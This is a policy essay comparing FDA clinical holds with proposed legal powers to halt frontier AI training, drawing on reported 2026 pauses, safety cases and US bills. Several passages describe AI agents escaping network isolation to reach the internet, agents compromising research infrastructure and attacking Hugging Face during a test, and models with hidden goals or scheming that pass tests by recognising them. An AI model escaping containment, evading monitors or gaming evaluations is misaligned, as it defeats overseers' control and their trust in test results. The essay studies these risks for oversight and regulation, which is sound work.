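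A 1997 law requires the FDA to answer a complete response within 30 days, with a written decision that gives reasons. The 30 days start only when the agency receives a response it considers complete. Suppose a sponsor replies on 1 March, and the FDA tells it on 31 March that a laboratory report is missing. If the sponsor sends the report on 30 April, the agency has until 30 May to decide. By then the trial has waited 90 days since the first reply, although the FDA has met every deadline.

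The agency must tell the sponsor what would make the response complete. If the review runs late, the trial stays on hold, but the agency is supposed to telephone the sponsor and explain what it is doing to finish the review.

Many disputes end before this procedure begins. The guidance says that discussion resolves most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate monitoring of patients.

### How long holds last

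There is little published data on how long holds last. The FDA aimed to answer 75% of sponsors' complete responses within 30 days in fiscal 1998, and raised the target to 90% for the following years. This target covers only the agency's response time, but a hold also includes the time the sponsor takes to prepare its response, which could be one month or two years.

More than half of the held INDs from fiscal 2013 became active within a year, and this is still the most useful figure. The rest were not necessarily dangerous, since a company can abandon a drug because it has run out of money or found a better candidate. The holds on magrolimab and on Biomea Fusion's diabetes drug each lasted about three months, but these may not be typical, because a company has more reason to announce the end of a hold than its decision to give up on a drug.

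*Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* found 298 suspended trials among 9,542, or 3.1%. Sponsors had suspended all of them voluntarily, so the study offers little evidence about FDA holds. It does illustrate a difficulty with counting outcomes, because a trial counted as still suspended unless someone had expressly ended it or lifted the suspension. A trial that a company had quietly abandoned would therefore look like an indefinite hold.

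### A deficiency that a sponsor can cure

NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* explains that a sponsor may need to do more studies or change its manufacturing process to get a hold lifted. In a simple case, toxicology data are missing and the sponsor may need to run studies to supply them.

Suppose a sponsor plans to give volunteers a drug every day for four weeks, but has tested it on rats and dogs for only two. A trial of this length normally requires animal studies at least as long, so the FDA imposes a hold and asks for four-week studies in both species. The sponsor doses the animals for four weeks and spends another ten examining their tissues and writing reports. With 30 days for the FDA's review, the trial can start after about 18 weeks. To start sooner, the sponsor could instead propose a two-week trial, which its existing data might support.

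Suppose the new studies show that dogs develop liver damage at any dose above 9 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing by 1.8, the standard conversion for dogs, gives 5 milligrams per kilogram in people, and the usual tenfold safety margin reduces that to 0.5. For a 60-kilogram adult, this is 30 milligrams, half the planned dose. The sponsor can still correct the deficiency by halving the dose and adding regular liver tests to the protocol.

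FDA reviewers can check all of this. They can look at the results for individual animals, recalculate the dose and reject the response if the sponsor has tested only rats. A successful response shows that the sponsor has supplied the information needed to judge whether the trial is a reasonable risk. It doesn't prove that the drug is safe, since animals sometimes tolerate a drug that injures people.

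An unexplained injury is harder to deal with. Doctors may never establish whether the treatment caused an injury like the Regenxbio patient's tumour. The sponsor may then have to offer closer monitoring or tighter limits on who can enrol instead of an explanation, and the FDA has to decide whether that is enough.

### Three stops in 2026

AI developers and the US government stopped work or restricted access on several occasions in 2026. Three of these stops show how work restarts in practice, though none was a clinical hold for AI. OpenAI's August pause has two rows in the table because the company held back one large training run for a separate reason.

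| Stop | Who ordered it | What it covered | What ended it | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause, August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest planned run, August | OpenAI | One reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's decision to go ahead | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models | Repairs and attempts by AI agents to break out | OpenAI |
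| Claude Fable 5 restriction, June | US government | Access by foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model entirely | Talks with the White House | The government, without a published standard |

### OpenAI's August pause

The August pause followed a series of smaller stops. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under new controls, while others needed further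 changes.

The same post, published on 18 August, announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses and extend its monitoring. In a September post, it said that the pause "did not halt all research". Even after the two weeks, many workloads involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and the company moved its safety research first.

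These conditions resemble those in a hold letter. An engineer can check whether a workload has moved to an isolated system, just as a reviewer can check whether a sponsor has tested its drug in dogs.

OpenAI held back its largest planned run for a less definite reason. It wanted to do smaller training runs and tests to get "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behaved as intended and responded to human oversight. In its August post, OpenAI did not specify a score or test that would be enough. It later said it had restarted the run on 28 August.

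Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The companies had different models and safeguards, so both could have been right, but they shared no standard that an outsider could have used to check whether they were.

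OpenAI's new monitoring system also includes a rule for stopping individual jobs. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the teams must pause the training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Work therefore stops when the teams are uncertain, as it does when the FDA imposes a hold for missing information. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

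### The September pause

On 20 September, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. Some news reports, including one that NDTV carried, say 2 September, which is almost certainly a mistake. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* takes the later date from OpenAI's incident report. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which also points to 20 September.

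OpenAI stopped the affected run, then all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. It set two conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network and to test the system further by attacking it. This resembled a hold letter much more than the August announcement about the largest run did, because OpenAI named a specific fault and said what would correct it.

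OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which allowed them to leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. The company says it repaired these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions before resuming training and internal use. It also barred frontier training from the live internet.

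The tests gave OpenAI good evidence that its defences had been inadequate, and some evidence that they were now better. In the statement The Tribune quotes, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that take more effort, or that the monitors would notice. That may still be a reasonable standard for a restart, since no large computer system is free of flaws, but OpenAI chose the standard and also decided that it had met it.

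A drug sponsor in the same position would have had to send its results to the FDA and wait for an answer. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, three weeks after it resumed training. Outside reviewers who had examined the company's internal systems earlier in the year had not verified its fixes.

OpenAI did not restart all of its training. IANS reports that the company decided not to train the model involved in the incident any further, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised what the model did. Although closing the gap made it safer to train other models, it apparently did not settle what to do about that model.

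### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

The US government took part in only one of the three cases, where it restricted who could use the models but did not restrict training. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that after Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used its export control powers to stop foreign nationals from using them, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone.

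The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* gives Anthropic's dates: the company cut off access on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Cato says Fable came back with new guardrails that limited what it could do and switched users to weaker models more often.

Cato's main criticism is that nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. By its account, another private company had raised concerns about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with officials and received assurances that the model was safe. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the restriction lifted.

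This account comes from a critic and gives the government's reasons only secondhand. Officials may have had better evidence than they disclosed. They also had a good reason not to publish details of a jailbreak that others could copy. The FDA normally sends hold letters only to the sponsor, so secrecy about a particular case would not by itself make an AI restriction worse than a clinical hold.

The lack of a published standard is a stronger objection. A drug company can read the grounds for a hold before it files an application, and it receives a written list of what it must correct. In Cato's account, Anthropic had no warning that the government might use export controls in this way. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI but prefers it to this informal process, because the FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks. The guardrails on the restored model might have been a sensible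 response to the jailbreak, but outsiders did not know what the government had asked for, so they could not judge whether the guardrails fixed the problem or only satisfied the negotiators.

### Safety cases as a complete response

AI companies already have a type of document they could use to respond to a halt order, the safety case. In its report on the September incident, OpenAI said its safety case was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false.

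A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that the evidence is good enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper counts training as part of development, so a regulator could ask for a safety case before a halted training run resumed.

For OpenAI's September pause, a very short one might look like this:

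- **Claim:** An agent in this training run is very unlikely to reach the internet without staff noticing.
- **Argument:** The network blocks nearly all attempts, and the monitoring system catches nearly all of those that get through.
- **Evidence:** Records of attacks on the network, tests of the monitoring system and logs from earlier runs.

The reasoning that links test results to a conclusion matters as much as the results. Suppose tests show that one serious attempt in 1,000 gets past the network, and that monitors miss one escape in 100. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds unnoticed. But an agent clever enough to beat the network may also be good at hiding. If monitors miss half of these escapes, the rate is one in 2,000, which is 50 times higher. A reviewer could accept both test results and still reject the one-in-100,000 figure, because the developer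 had tested the monitors only against clumsy agents.

This makes a safety case a better basis for a complete response than a set of test scores. When a new incident disproves one assumption, as happened in September, the developer can find the conclusions that depended on it, then repair the fault or add another safeguard. A reviewer can then check whether the argument holds again.

Other industries have used safety cases for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that the law requires offshore energy companies to produce them. The paper argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name without adopting enough of the practice. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases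 mostly concern the moment of deployment, and tend to rely on testers' failure to find anything wrong with the model.

Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. An aircraft is safe to fly mainly because engineers have reduced the danger at each stage of the design, though they also test how an engine copes with a bird strike. A safety case that relies on final tests can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision someone has already made.

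A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a halted training run has a strong incentive to look for an argument that lets it continue. If the regulator asks only about the model's latest test results, the developer may be able to pass without explaining how the model acquired its dangerous behaviour. A useful response would also have to cover the training data, the tasks and the scoring system. Some precautions might need to be applied at an earlier stage of training, in which case the developer would have to go back to an older checkpoint.

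Feakins and colleagues respond to Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that in established industries, the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This is a good answer if a developer follows the full practice, but a regulator would have to make sure that it did.

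OpenAI moved some way towards this during its September pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, do not apply to a model's use inside or outside the company.

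*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report by 卜 on the guidelines, describes a strict review process. A second employee would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the run, and any one of them could veto it. Auditors would get enough access to check the contents. The company would also have a plan ready to pause all training that depended on the safety case if someone discovered a problem that might invalidate it.

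The dissenting report is a particularly good idea, because an author who wants a run to continue may not notice the weakest step in the argument. An AI regulator could require one in every complete response. But the people with a veto all work for the company and would face pressure to let a valuable run go ahead. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and that its Safety Advisory Group might review decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These arrangements add reviewers but do not give an outside authority the kind of final decision that the FDA has over a clinical hold.

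### Specific faults and general doubt

A regulator could use this procedure to lift a halt over a specific fault, because both sides would know what the developer has to do. In September, OpenAI's engineers could find the gap in the network, close it and test the repair. Developers could also correct some faults in training. Suppose a regulator learns on day 60 of a run that the scoring system has been rewarding break-ins since day 40. The developer can correct the scoring, return to the day-40 checkpoint and train again. With the 100,000 processors from the earlier example, repeating those 20 days would cost about $120 million.

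Officials might instead halt work over a general suspicion that a model is hiding goals its developer never intended. The developer may have no test that can rule this out, because a model with hidden goals might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

Some invented numbers show how much less a clean result would mean. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a network still has a gap after repairs, and testers would find such a gap 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a gap falls to

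(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1%.

Now suppose officials also think there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden goals. A model without them passes a behavioural test 99% of the time, and a model with them passes 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test. If the model passes, the chance that it has hidden goals is still

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2%.

In both cases the developer has done what the regulator asked, but only the network test has given officials much reason to change their minds.

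Better tests would provide stronger evidence. Feakins and colleagues mention research on the internal workings of models as a possible source. If such a method cut the pass rate of models with hidden goals from 90% to 20%, a pass would reduce the chance of hidden goals to about 2.2%. Researchers would first have to show that the method could detect hidden goals in new models, not only in those they had trained to have them.

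Developers can sometimes trace a general doubt about a model to a specific fault. Under OpenAI's guidelines, researchers should look for the cause of serious misbehaviour by removing parts of the training and seeing what changes, or by rerunning the model from the same point. If they find that a few badly designed tasks caused the behaviour, they can remove those tasks and retrain the model. This is the best reason to think that some worries about a model's aims can be resolved, but the method only works for misbehaviour that someone has already noticed.

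A regulator could also choose a measurable substitute for the risk it is worried about. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers reported that a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. An order could give the developer a clear target by requiring a result below 1% before work resumed. Officials would have to accept that a model could meet this target and still have hidden goals. They would also have to decide how much of the remaining risk the public should bear, and nobody has agreed on a figure for AI.

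If the regulator refused to accept any substitute for proof that the model had no hidden goals, the developer could not write a complete response, and the halt would last until the science improved. Other frontier developers would have just as much trouble providing that proof, so a regulator that applied its rule consistently would have to stop them too. The order would in effect be a ban on frontier training, even if the regulator called it temporary.

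The FDA's 1999 guidance on transplants from apes and monkeys came close to this, because no single company could fill the gaps in knowledge about infection by correcting its own application. The agency did at least announce the policy publicly and apply it to all research of that kind. A similar policy might be justified for AI if the danger were great enough, but a government would have to defend it as a ban. It could not excuse thin evidence by arguing that developers would soon be able to fix the problem.

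## Which features of a hold can be carried over

To halt a training run temporarily, a government needs a law that sets out who can order the halt, on what grounds, and how it ends. The United States had no such law at the start of December 2026, but it had four bills and a draft from Anthropic that lawmakers could compare with the clinical hold.

### The five proposals

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), introduced in July 2026, Section 8 comes closest to a clinical hold. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, so the power would extend to training. But the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could argue that the power does not cover a pretraining run that has not yet reached that total.

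In the same month, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident.

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that the company had been pitching it to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other federal agency could stop one.

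The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, concerns the release of AI models. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before releasing it, and would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would forbid companies to develop or deploy it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes their summary, whose definition covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or are capable enough to dominate humans.

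| Proposal | Who can stop the work | What triggers the power | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident, such as a model hiding its actions from monitors, or causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Not expressly |
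| AEGIS draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act | Yes |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department, through rules based on NSA reviews | A planned release | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in the statute itself | Work on a system that meets the definition | Yes, permanently |

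The casualty figures are not directly comparable because the Kill Switch Act's 10 deaths must already have happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act's 50 need only be forecast. The FRONTIER Act could therefore apply before anyone is hurt, even though its threshold is higher.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which Anadolu describes as the bill's immediate catalyst. The bill applies to companies that offer a system to outside users and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and one of the models was unreleased. The government could reply that the bill limits red-teaming to a "controlled environment", which the agents had left. The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack,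 which may explain the mismatch.

None of the five proposals had become law by 1 December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January, when any bill that has not passed will lapse. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

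### Stopping first and explaining later

The FDA can stop a trial by telephone and send its reasons up to 30 days later. This feature can be carried over unchanged, because a dangerous training run can do harm while officials write a full explanation, and if the order to stop proves unjustified, the developer can resume from its last checkpoint.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination, and it would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, much as FDA reviewers try to talk to a sponsor before imposing a hold. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing.

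Even a provisional order would have to describe the conduct that prompted it and state the criteria for lifting it. The FDA does not have to do either when it imposes a hold by telephone, but the stricter rule suits AI. For example, when OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August, it did not name any test that would be enough to restart the run.

The AEGIS draft would require a judge's approval before any stop. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a defence of this requirement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace and chemical dangers, but says a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. thezvi replies that some AI mistakes can't be undone, so the government should take a model down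 first and argue about it later.

Courts can act quickly. In the workplace cases Cimino mentions, as thezvi points out, the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer first. The proof the AEGIS draft demands may be a bigger obstacle than the judge. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft, who says that the head of the agency would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. Ruling out every alternative might take officials weeks, though a judge could sign an order in an afternoon. The court would give the agency head's finding no deference and would have to consider the harm to the developer.

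### Who should decide

At the FDA, the person who stops a trial is usually a career official who runs a review division and doesn't need a court's permission. A legislature could immediately let an official stop AI training without a court's permission. To have career experts make that decision, the Commerce Department would have to build an office of people who understand AI training.

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary, a cabinet member, would decide on halts. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could reject the advice. The Kill Switch Act would also give the decision to a cabinet secretary, who would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence.

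Both arrangements put the decision much higher than the FDA does. This makes somebody prominent responsible for a large economic decision, but also makes the decision easier for a president to influence. A better copy of the hold would let the head of the technical office decide, and allow the Secretary to overrule them only in writing and with published reasons.

### Missing information as a ground

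None of the five proposals would let an official stop a training run because the developer had not supplied enough information to assess it. Of the features of a hold that they omit, this is the most useful. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act requires a "present or impending" catastrophic risk for a temporary stop. That is closer to the FDA's test for its most drastic power, terminating an IND immediately ("immediate and substantial danger"), than to its test for a hold.

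The FRONTIER Act contains parts of an information-based power. A large developer could not train a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers the developer's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside reviewers and give them unredacted records. A developer that refused could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. On the earlier estimate, leaving 100,000 processors idle costs $6 million a day, so the developer might find it cheaper to pay the fine and keep training.

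This ground could transfer if the law listed what a developer had to supply, such as records of how the scoring system graded each part of a run. An official could then point to a missing item. Without a list, a hostile official could always ask for one more test.

Amodei's November proposals go some way towards this. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants risk assessments to cover internal training, and wants the government to be able to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Because this test depends on whether safeguards have kept up, an official could apply it without predicting an imminent disaster. The proposals go further than the draft Anthropic was circulating six weeks earlier. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at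 least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay.

### Stopping part of the work

A partial hold transfers well if developers register each training job separately. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict any part of a model's development or use, for particular people or purposes, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, an order could forbid a developer from training a model on hacking tasks until the developer disconnects the training computers from the internet.

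The bill also deals with copies and imitations. In the earlier example of a pretrained model with three branches, an order naming the programming model would automatically cover any later version made by changing that model's weights. It would also cover any smaller, distilled model that the developer later trained on the programming model's answers. The order would not cover a distilled model that already existed unless the Secretary named it too. Nor would it cover the biology branch, which came from the same pretrained weights and not from the programming model. The Secretary would have to know about all these models on the day of the order, which is why registration matters.

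The AI Kill Switch Act has more steps between doing nothing and shutting a system down. Officials would consider requiring developers to be able to slow a model, limit its computing power, switch off one capability or move customers to an earlier version. These steps work for a model in use but are less useful for training, because a run at half speed produces much the same model in twice the time.

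### People who depend on the product

Patients can sometimes stay on a drug during a clinical hold if stopping would hurt them. Lawmakers need an equivalent exception for any order that stops a model already in use, but not for a halt to training alone, because outsiders do not yet rely on an unfinished model.

The June restriction on Anthropic's models shows why. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that the government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, dates this to 26 June, two weeks after the company had withdrawn the model from everyone. Two weeks is a long time for a power company to go without a tool it uses to find flaws in its security. The FRONTIER Act's flexible scope would allow such an exception from the first day, but only if officials thought of it while drafting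 the order.

### Suspension and saved weights

Suspension carries over well to AI training, as long as the developer keeps the saved weights safe. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve the weights and operating records of any system covered by an order, which protects the evidence. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a temporary stop could become permanent because nobody acts to lift it.

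The FRONTIER Act has the reverse problem, because its orders expire but the emergency power doesn't require the developer to preserve the weights or restrict access to them. The bill includes "storage" in its definition of catastrophic risk but not in the list of activities the Secretary can suspend. The Secretary could partly get around this by banning internal use until the developer encrypts its copies.

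Sanders and Casar reject suspension in favor of a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar as saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." If no safe version of such a system is possible, he is right that asking a developer for a corrective plan makes no sense. But their definition describes a finished system, and a regulator would have to decide during training whether a run would produce one. A ban would therefore require some of the same forecasts and tests as a temporary halt, and it would leave less chance to correct a mistake.

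### The burden and the clock

After a clinical hold, the sponsor is responsible for responding. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would carry more of the burden. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. To keep a halt in place, the Secretary would have to make a new finding every 90 days.

The FDA's practice of making the developer produce the evidence should still transfer, because an AI developer has the logs, the checkpoints and the engineers. But a duty to prove that a model is safe would not work, as a lawsuit by eight states against OpenAI shows. According to thezvi, the states want a court to bar the company from creating models capable of improving themselves until it can ensure that they "will be aligned with human values". OpenAI does not currently know how to write a document that would meet that condition.

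Every proposal with a deadline also needs a rule for what happens when officials miss it:

| Decision | Deadline | If officials miss it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reply to a sponsor's complete response | 30 days | The hold continues |
| NSA review under the American AI Security Act | 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | The developer may release the model |
| Reconsideration under the AI Kill Switch Act | 5 days | The order stands |
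| Application to lift an order under the FRONTIER Act | 14 days | The order stands until it expires |
| Renewal of a final order under the FRONTIER Act | 90 days | The order expires |

The American AI Security Act's default is the riskiest of these. If the NSA had too few staff, or a model was unusually hard to test, the developer could release the model without a completed review, and the release might be irreversible. The rule gives officials a reason to hurry, but letting a named official grant a short extension would do that with less risk.

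Expiry makes more sense for a halt already in force, since it stops officials from keeping a run frozen through inaction. The FRONTIER Act's schedule is tight, though. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing on 11 March, the last permitted day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide, and the order expires on 15 April. A decision on 10 April would leave five days to issue a final order, which would last until mid-July. If the Secretary misses that window, the Act does not allow a second provisional order on the same facts.

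### Objections to the power itself

The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic is the best evidence that a government could misuse a power to halt training. *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (Raul, 2026) describes how the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Raul signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but Lawfare also called the designation legally dubious. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by thezvi, concedes that someone who takes safety seriously might still want a weaker shutdown power if they distrusted the executive branch.

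All of this happened without a law on training halts. In June, the administration used export controls instead, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the administration had not made the order public. A company is safer with a statute that requires published reasons than with an official who can improvise. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government, including the president, could limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure.

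That protection has two gaps. First, an official who wanted to punish a company could cite some other ground, as the Pentagon did. Second, apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. An official could therefore stop a company's work for up to 45 days, long enough to ruin a product launch, without defending the facts before a judge. Allowing quick court review after the order takes effect would close the second gap without making officials wait for permission to act.

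Critics have also objected to the June order on free speech grounds. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes some who called it "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk". The argument fits an order that cuts off a model's users better than one that stops a company from training, but American courts could well have to decide whether it applies to both.

Officials could also be wrong, especially if they rely on verbal evidence, as Cato says they did in June. The FRONTIER Act would require a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary had already published methods for making one. Congress could set a deadline for publishing the methods so that the Secretary couldn't avoid the assessment by never publishing them.

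A halt would delay useful systems as well as dangerous ones. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act deny that safety controls slow an industry down. Rep. Lieu's office quotes Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, who says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers able to shut down their agents will win more customers. A hospital might plausibly prefer such a supplier, but being able to shut down its agents doesn't spare a company the time it loses when the government stops its training run. Narrow orders and short expiry dates address this problem better, because they limit how much work a mistaken order can delay.

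Another worry is that large companies would benefit. Out of Control quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Big developers can afford more lawyers, and one with five training runs can survive a halt that would bankrupt a company with a single run. But the bills exempt most small firms, through the Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue test and the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Sacks's theory also fits poorly with Anthropic's AEGIS draft. A company that wanted a regulator to crush its rivals would presumably make halts easy to impose, but critics attacked the draft for making them too difficult.

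Those critics think the greater danger is a power that nobody can use in time. thezvi argues that with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, an incident like the Hugging Face attack would not trigger anything. This is slightly too strong, because the threshold in both the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft refers to a risk of harm, and an official could treat a small attack as evidence of a larger one to come. Still, a company's lawyers could easily dispute this, since nobody died and the agents seemed mainly focused on how the test worked. Calvin adds that the AEGIS draft appears to stop states from ordering halts, so no state could step in if the federal test were too strict.

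A faster halt would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until a week after it ended. A halt could only have prevented a later attack, and for that, a threshold low enough to cover a serious break-in matters more than whether an official can act in an hour or a day.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is training the programming, biology and office branches from the earlier example. On day 40 of the programming branch, staff check 2,000 training sessions and find six in which the model tried to reach a computer outside its assigned network. It succeeded twice. The developer had promised in its filing to keep records of how the scoring system graded each session, but the records for these six are missing.

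The head of the regulator's technical office telephones the developer and halts the programming branch because legally required information is missing and there is a demonstrated, direct risk to outsiders. The official does not have to predict 50 deaths. None of the five proposals would clearly allow an order on this basis.

The halt covers further training of the programming branch, internal use of its checkpoints, and any new model trained from its weights or on its answers. The other two branches continue, but the developer has seven days to search their sessions for similar attempts.

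The developer puts every checkpoint from the programming branch into locked storage and deletes none until investigators have worked out when the attempts began.

Written reasons follow within seven days, and the developer can then ask a court to review them. The regulator has 14 days to answer a complete response. If the regulator misses that deadline, the halt continues but expires on day 45 of the order unless the official publishes new findings. If the branch uses 20,000 processors at $2.50 an hour each, 45 idle days would cost $54 million.

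To have the halt lifted, the developer must close both routes out of the network and find out whether the scoring system rewarded the attempts. It must then correct the fault and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the attempts began. If that means repeating 15 days of training, the extra computing costs $18 million. Finally, the retrained model must complete 3,000 varied tasks without trying to leave its network. If retraining had changed nothing, and the model still tried in 0.3% of sessions, its chance of passing would be

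0.997³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,000.

A pass would therefore be strong evidence that the repair worked, as long as the model behaved the same way in the tests as in training. If the model had not improved, but recognised 90% of the tests as tests and behaved well in those, its rate of attempts across all the tests would be 0.03%, and it would have a 41% chance of passing.

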